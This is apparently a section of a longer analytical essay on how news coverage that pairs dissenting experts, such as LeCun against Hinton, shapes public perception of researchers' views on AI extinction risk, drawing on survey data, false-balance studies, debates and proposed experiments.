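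These figures also settle some claims made in 2023 about what less vocal researchers believed. LeCun's claim that a "silent majority" of researchers didn't believe in extinction threats is wrong if disbelief means a probability near zero. If it means a probability below 10%, he was right on most of the questions in that autumn's survey, but a year later the share was a point or two short of half. Cho agreed that the people raising the alarm were a fringe even within machine learning, which was true of those who signed letters and gave interviews but not if he meant everyone who saw a serious chance of disaster. Hendrycks said that many colleagues would admit to concern in private. The 2024 wave supports him, since about 760 of the 1,489 people who answered the direct questions put the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

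News stories have begun to use the survey. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from Washington State's public affairs network TVW, quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Citing AI Impacts, Scher gives the median view as something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". The question researchers answered also included the possibility that people survive without power over their future. Scher leaves this out, which makes his version grimmer. A few lines later, LeCun calls the risk of an AI takeover overblown. The median shows readers that his estimate of the risk is well below the middle of his profession, but not whether 10% or 25% of researchers agree with him.

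## Experiments on how readers judge paired experts

The Washington State network that quoted Scher's 10% survey figure also quoted LeCun, a dissenting laureate, a few lines later. Psychologists have tested how people respond to a survey figure paired with a dissenting expert, using films and economics instead of AI. Their experiments were prompted by a complaint about climate news.

### Where the complaint comes from

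In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined how the Los Angeles Times, The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times and The Washington Post covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 news stories, set aside opinion pieces and letters, and drew a sample of 636.

In that sample, 340 stories dealt with whether people were causing the warming. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the views that people contributed to it and that natural fluctuations could explain it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasized the human contribution, which the Boykoffs thought came closest to the science. About 6% emphasized doubt, and another 6% mentioned only the human contribution. By this standard, a reporter could quote a doubter without creating false balance, as long as the story made clear which view most scientists held.

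The Boykoffs also classified 367 stories about what to do, and counted 78% as balanced between cautious or voluntary steps and urgent or mandatory ones. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that the newspapers misreported the science but objects to this second count, because what the science says and what governments should do are separate questions. Scientists can agree that a danger exists and still disagree about mandatory limits. Stories about AI mix the same two questions when they present Hinton's fear of extinction and LeCun's opposition to a pause as opposing views.

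The consensus was also changing while the newspapers were covering it. In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasized the human contribution, but balanced stories predominated from 1990. The Boykoffs judged the coverage against the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. But the IPCC finding they cite, of a "discernible" human effect, dates from 1996, so some of the balanced stories from the early 1990s may have reflected real uncertainty.

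Lobbyists noticed journalists' habit of balancing opposing views. In a draft plan leaked in 1998, industry opponents of climate action proposed spending $600,000 on media relations and measuring success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

The Boykoffs counted news stories but did not test how readers responded to them. The *Consensus Handbook* (2024), a guide to communicating scientific agreement on climate change, reports that people on average think 67% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, when the measured figure is 97%. Only 13% of Americans know that the figure is above 90%. Balanced coverage could have produced this gap, but so could politicians, lobbyists and people's own reluctance to believe the scientists.

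### Koehler's films and economists

*Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) reports experiments designed to isolate the effect of the quotations. In earlier studies by other researchers, people read either one-sided or balanced articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism, and those who read the balanced articles thought that experts disagreed more. But the articles were their only information about expert opinion. Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, told all his participants exactly how many experts held each view and showed quotations to only some of them.

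In Koehler's first three experiments, American volunteers recruited online estimated the overall scores that a review website had given to ten films from 2013. Critics had largely agreed that five of the films were good and had disagreed about the other five. Koehler removed the titles and showed every participant a table with the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews for each film. One group also saw an extract from the most positive review and one from the most negative, each labeled as such.

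People who read the extracts separated the good films from the mediocre ones slightly less sharply, though the extracts should have made no difference, since the table already counted the reviews they came from. In the first experiment, these people gave the good films an average of 88.4 and the mediocre ones 54.1, while people who saw only the tables gave them 90.0 and 54.6. On Koehler's measure, which adjusts for how each person uses the scale, the effect was small in both experiments, at 0.29 standard deviations in the first and 0.35 in the second.

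In the third experiment, Koehler had participants rate each extract before they judged the film, and the effect grew to 0.59. He suggested that quotations might matter more in real news, where readers give them more attention than they give a background sentence about what most experts think.

He also asked those participants whether the critics generally agreed with one another. People who had read the opposed extracts gave an average agreement rating of 2.53, about 1.1 standard deviations below the 3.63 given by people who had seen only the tables. A third group, which had read two typical reviews of each film, gave 4.48. The effect on perceived agreement is the largest in the paper but also the least surprising, because one of the statements was that the reviews "often disagreed with one another", and the first group had just read ten pairs of reviews that did.

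Koehler's last experiment used a panel of economists from leading American universities, whom the University of Chicago polls on policy questions. Each of the 393 participants in his analysis saw one of four statements, with the percentages of the panel that agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. Some also saw a short comment from an economist on each side. Koehler then asked the participants, among other things, how likely two economists picked at random from the panel were to share an opinion. The last column of the table gives the correct answer, which is the sum of the squares of the three shares.

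| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed | Chance that two economists share an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times makes consumers better off | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason why typical wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

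Koehler combined three questions about agreement into one measure. The comments considerably lowered perceived agreement on the first two statements, where the economists nearly all agreed, but made little difference on the two divided statements. They also made people less likely to think there was enough agreement on the first two to guide government policy.

This effect was also small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings that the rest of the design left unexplained. It was weakest when readers estimated how many of 20 other economists would agree with the statement, which was the question closest to a survey result. On that question, the comments did not reduce the difference between estimates for settled and divided issues by a statistically significant amount.

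Participants saw the percentages either before or after the comments, and the order made no difference, so reporters probably can't solve the problem by putting the survey figure first. People were more willing to base policy on the panel's view when the economist who agreed with the statement came first, with average ratings of 3.25 versus 2.87 on a five-point scale. This may be a fluke, because Koehler tested the order of the two comments on several measures and found an effect only on this one.

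Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reported that people who read the comments were about one-third less likely to believe that the experts agreed. Koehler's paper gives average ratings, not that figure. The magazine also said that people who hear about the 97% consensus will still think there is a controversy if a reporter interviews a climate change denier. That is too strong for these results, since Koehler's participants relied heavily on the numbers they were shown and the quotations only partly offset their effect.

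Koehler did not test why this happens, but he offered several explanations. One is that people find it hard to discount evidence even when they know how it was selected. In a 1980 experiment, people who watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard drew conclusions about guards in general, though they had reason to know he was unusual. Readers who know that a reporter called LeCun because he disagrees may make the same mistake. Another explanation is that two opposed comments lead people to picture two camps, which pushes their estimates toward an even split.

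### Does a survey figure help?

Everyone in Koehler's experiments saw the count, so he could not measure how much it improves on quotations alone. Other researchers have tested this, and according to Koehler, several experiments published in 2015 showed that telling readers where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies reduces the distortion from a balanced article. In one, on environmental news, a phrase identifying an expert as one of the few who disagreed did not entirely remove the distortion. In another, on vaccines and autism, figures worked better alongside a photograph of one or more scientists representing the majority. Koehler's summary does not give the size of these effects.

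Journalists call this approach weight-of-evidence reporting, and the BBC is among the organizations that have adopted it, according to *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*. A later study, described in Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022), also found that the false balance this approach addresses can lead audiences to doubt the consensus on climate change.

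Correcting what people think experts believe may not change what they believe themselves. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, a critique of one well-known study of consensus messages, cites several other studies in which telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change did not change their beliefs or their support for policies. This matters to campaigners, but it doesn't justify leaving the consensus figure out of a news story, since a reporter's job is to describe expert opinion accurately whether or not readers adopt it.

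### AI has no 97%

Climate scientists had a consensus that news coverage could distort, but AI researchers disagree about the risk from AI. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51% put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more, and the rest put it lower.

Koehler asks how often two randomly chosen experts would agree. If 97% of climate scientists hold one view and 3% the other, two of them will agree 94% of the time. If the majority were only 67%, as the public imagines, they would agree 56% of the time. AI researchers split evenly at the 10% line, so two of them would agree 50% of the time, and one quotation from each side gives about the right impression. This fits Koehler's finding that the comments did little harm on statements that divided the economists.

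The 10% line is a choice, however. If the question is instead whether the risk is close to zero, as LeCun thinks, and 10% to 25% of researchers agree with him, two randomly chosen researchers would share an opinion 63% to 82% of the time. A laureate pairing would then exaggerate the disagreement, though much less than a climate debate does.

Economists in Koehler's panel could agree, disagree or say they were uncertain, but AI researchers give odds, which are more like film scores. Koehler's film extracts came from the best and worst reviews. A laureate pairing is more lopsided, because LeCun is at the low end of researchers' estimates, while Hinton's public estimate of 10% to 20% is just above the middle.

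Koehler's experiments don't show which way this would mislead people. Two readers could both correctly conclude that scientists disagree and still misjudge the typical researcher in opposite directions. A reader who knows Hinton's 15% figure might take it as the most alarmed view, put the typical researcher halfway between that and zero, at 7% or 8%, and underestimate how worried the field is. A reader who knows only that newspapers call Hinton a doomer might imagine that he thinks disaster is 90% likely, put the typical researcher near 45%, and overestimate the worry. In 2023, most of the stories compared earlier gave no odds for anyone, so the second mistake was easy to make.

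### The Munk Debate, June 2023

Koehler suspected that video of two experts debating would distort people's impressions more than short written comments. The closest thing to a live laureate pairing took place on 22 June 2023 at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, before a sold-out audience. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, argued for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it. (She is not the Margaret Mitchell who criticized Hinton.)

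The audience at the Munk debate on AI risk voted before and after Bengio and Tegmark argued against LeCun and Mitchell. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that 67% supported the motion at the start and that 92% said they were willing to change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organizers asked people to vote later by email. They first showed a result of 61% in favor and later posted a tally of 64%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

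The swing is too small to mean much. Nobody outside the organization knows how many people answered the email. If opponents of the motion were about 14% more likely to reply than supporters, the result would have fallen from 67% to 64% without anyone changing sides. The votes also don't support the claim by Munk Debates (2023), publicizing an article in The Hub, a Canadian news site, that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions. A net change of three points could come from 3% of the audience moving one way, or from 20% moving one way and 17% the other.

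Von Wendt openly sides with Bengio and Tegmark, but his account is useful for what the four speakers believed. Tegmark put the risk above 10%, LeCun compared it to the risk of being wiped out by an asteroid, and Mitchell considered it negligible. LeCun expected machines to surpass people eventually, though he thought important pieces were missing, while Mitchell did not expect this in the foreseeable future. The two skeptics therefore disagreed on one of the main questions, which the vote could not show. Von Wendt speculates that Mitchell's flat dismissal made LeCun look like the moderate on the stage. If he is right, the choice of the other speakers affects where an audience thinks the middle is, but a blogger's impression is weak evidence.

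Even an attentive listener could mix up the two kinds of claim. Von Wendt first recorded Bengio as putting the probability of an existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. A commenter, evidently Bengio, corrected the post, explaining that the range was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety.

The vote in Toronto was also on whether AI was a threat, while the question that concerns reporters is how many researchers thought so. Someone could have left the hall with the same view of the threat and still been badly wrong about how many researchers believed in it.

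### An audience at Harvard, March 2026

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

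Participants twice estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similar loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely without outside interference. Among the 89 people whose two answers could be matched, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

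People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about these arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The newcomers are probably the closest match to newspaper readers, but they are not a sample of them, because all 15 chose to attend a lecture on this subject.

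Self-selection is unusually easy to see here because the researchers also asked about the exact sentence in the CAIS statement. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 people agreed with it, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Some of the difference may come from the passage of time, but a lecture on a book with "everyone dies" in its title will draw people who already take the idea seriously.

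Survey response narrowed the sample further. About 180 people attended, 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second, and responses could be matched across the two for only half of the audience. People who had just heard a speaker argue for a high number may also have felt some pressure to give one, though the survey was anonymous. Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk, as he and Kestin disclose.

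Support for the motion fell slightly in Toronto after two skeptics had equal time, and estimates of the danger rose at Harvard after one worried speaker had most of the speaking time. These results don't establish that pairing experts makes people less alarmed. Neither organizer had a comparison group that heard the same material in another format, so nobody can separate the effect of the format from the effect of the speakers. The events were also almost three years apart, and the audiences answered different questions.

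### Do extinction headlines distract people?

Bender, Mitchell, and Richards and colleagues all argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some saw headlines about its immediate harms, and others saw headlines about its benefits.

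Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported that people were much more concerned about AI's immediate harms than about extinction. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, headlines about catastrophe made participants more afraid of it, but these participants still worried more about bias and lost jobs.

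Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), a team from advocacy groups, came to a similar view, although they want the public to press for better governance of AI. They concluded that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting engagement. In their message tests, concern rose when messages dealt with nearer harms, such as lost work, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture themselves in an extinction story. Campaigners have an interest in finding messages that work, so their willingness to give up the most dramatic one is some evidence for their conclusion.

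The Zurich experiments are strong evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, that readers who see a headline about extinction stop caring about discrimination. They are weaker evidence about the worry Cho and the Noema writers shared, that attention to extinction would crowd other dangers out of legislators' work. Legislators' time and newspapers' front pages are limited, whereas a survey respondent can become more concerned about one danger without becoming less concerned about another. Headline experiments cannot show how legislators spend their time.

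### A test of the laureates themselves

None of these experiments set Hinton against LeCun in a news story and asked readers what AI researchers think. Researchers could test this inexpensively by writing a short report on a new extinction warning in four versions. The first would have no quotations from scientists and no figures. The second would quote Hinton giving a warning and LeCun dismissing it. The third would give the results of the AI Impacts survey, and the fourth would have both the quotations and the results. The report should use the scientists' real names, because their fame is part of what needs testing.

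Each participant would then divide 100 imaginary AI researchers into three groups, according to whether they put the chance of disaster below 10%, between 10% and 25%, or above 25%. The 2024 survey suggests that the answer is about 49, 25 and 26. Someone who took the laureates to represent two equal camps might answer 50, 0 and 50, which is almost right about how many researchers are above 10% but puts 25 of the 100 in the wrong group. Asking participants whether experts agree would not reveal this mistake.

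A fifth version could quote experts in proportion to their numbers, as Koehler proposed for his own experiments. Four researchers would nearly match the proportions here, two from the lowest group and one from each of the others. This would also be easier to read than a paragraph of percentages.

The researchers would need about 400 people for each version to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, somewhat smaller than the smallest effect Koehler found with the films. They would need about 800 for each version to tell whether the survey figures cancel the effect of the quotations. Five versions would take 4,000 people, fewer than half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The participants should come from a general panel and should not know the subject in advance, which would avoid the problem in Toronto and at Harvard. The researchers should ask separately for each person's own estimate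 of the danger, because a story could change what readers think of the experts without changing what they think of AI.

Experimenters would have to score the answers leniently. If worried researchers were more likely to answer the 2024 survey, the true share below 10% could be well above 49%, so participants who guessed 60% shouldn't count as wrong. But those who left the middle group empty would be wrong on any plausible reading of the survey.
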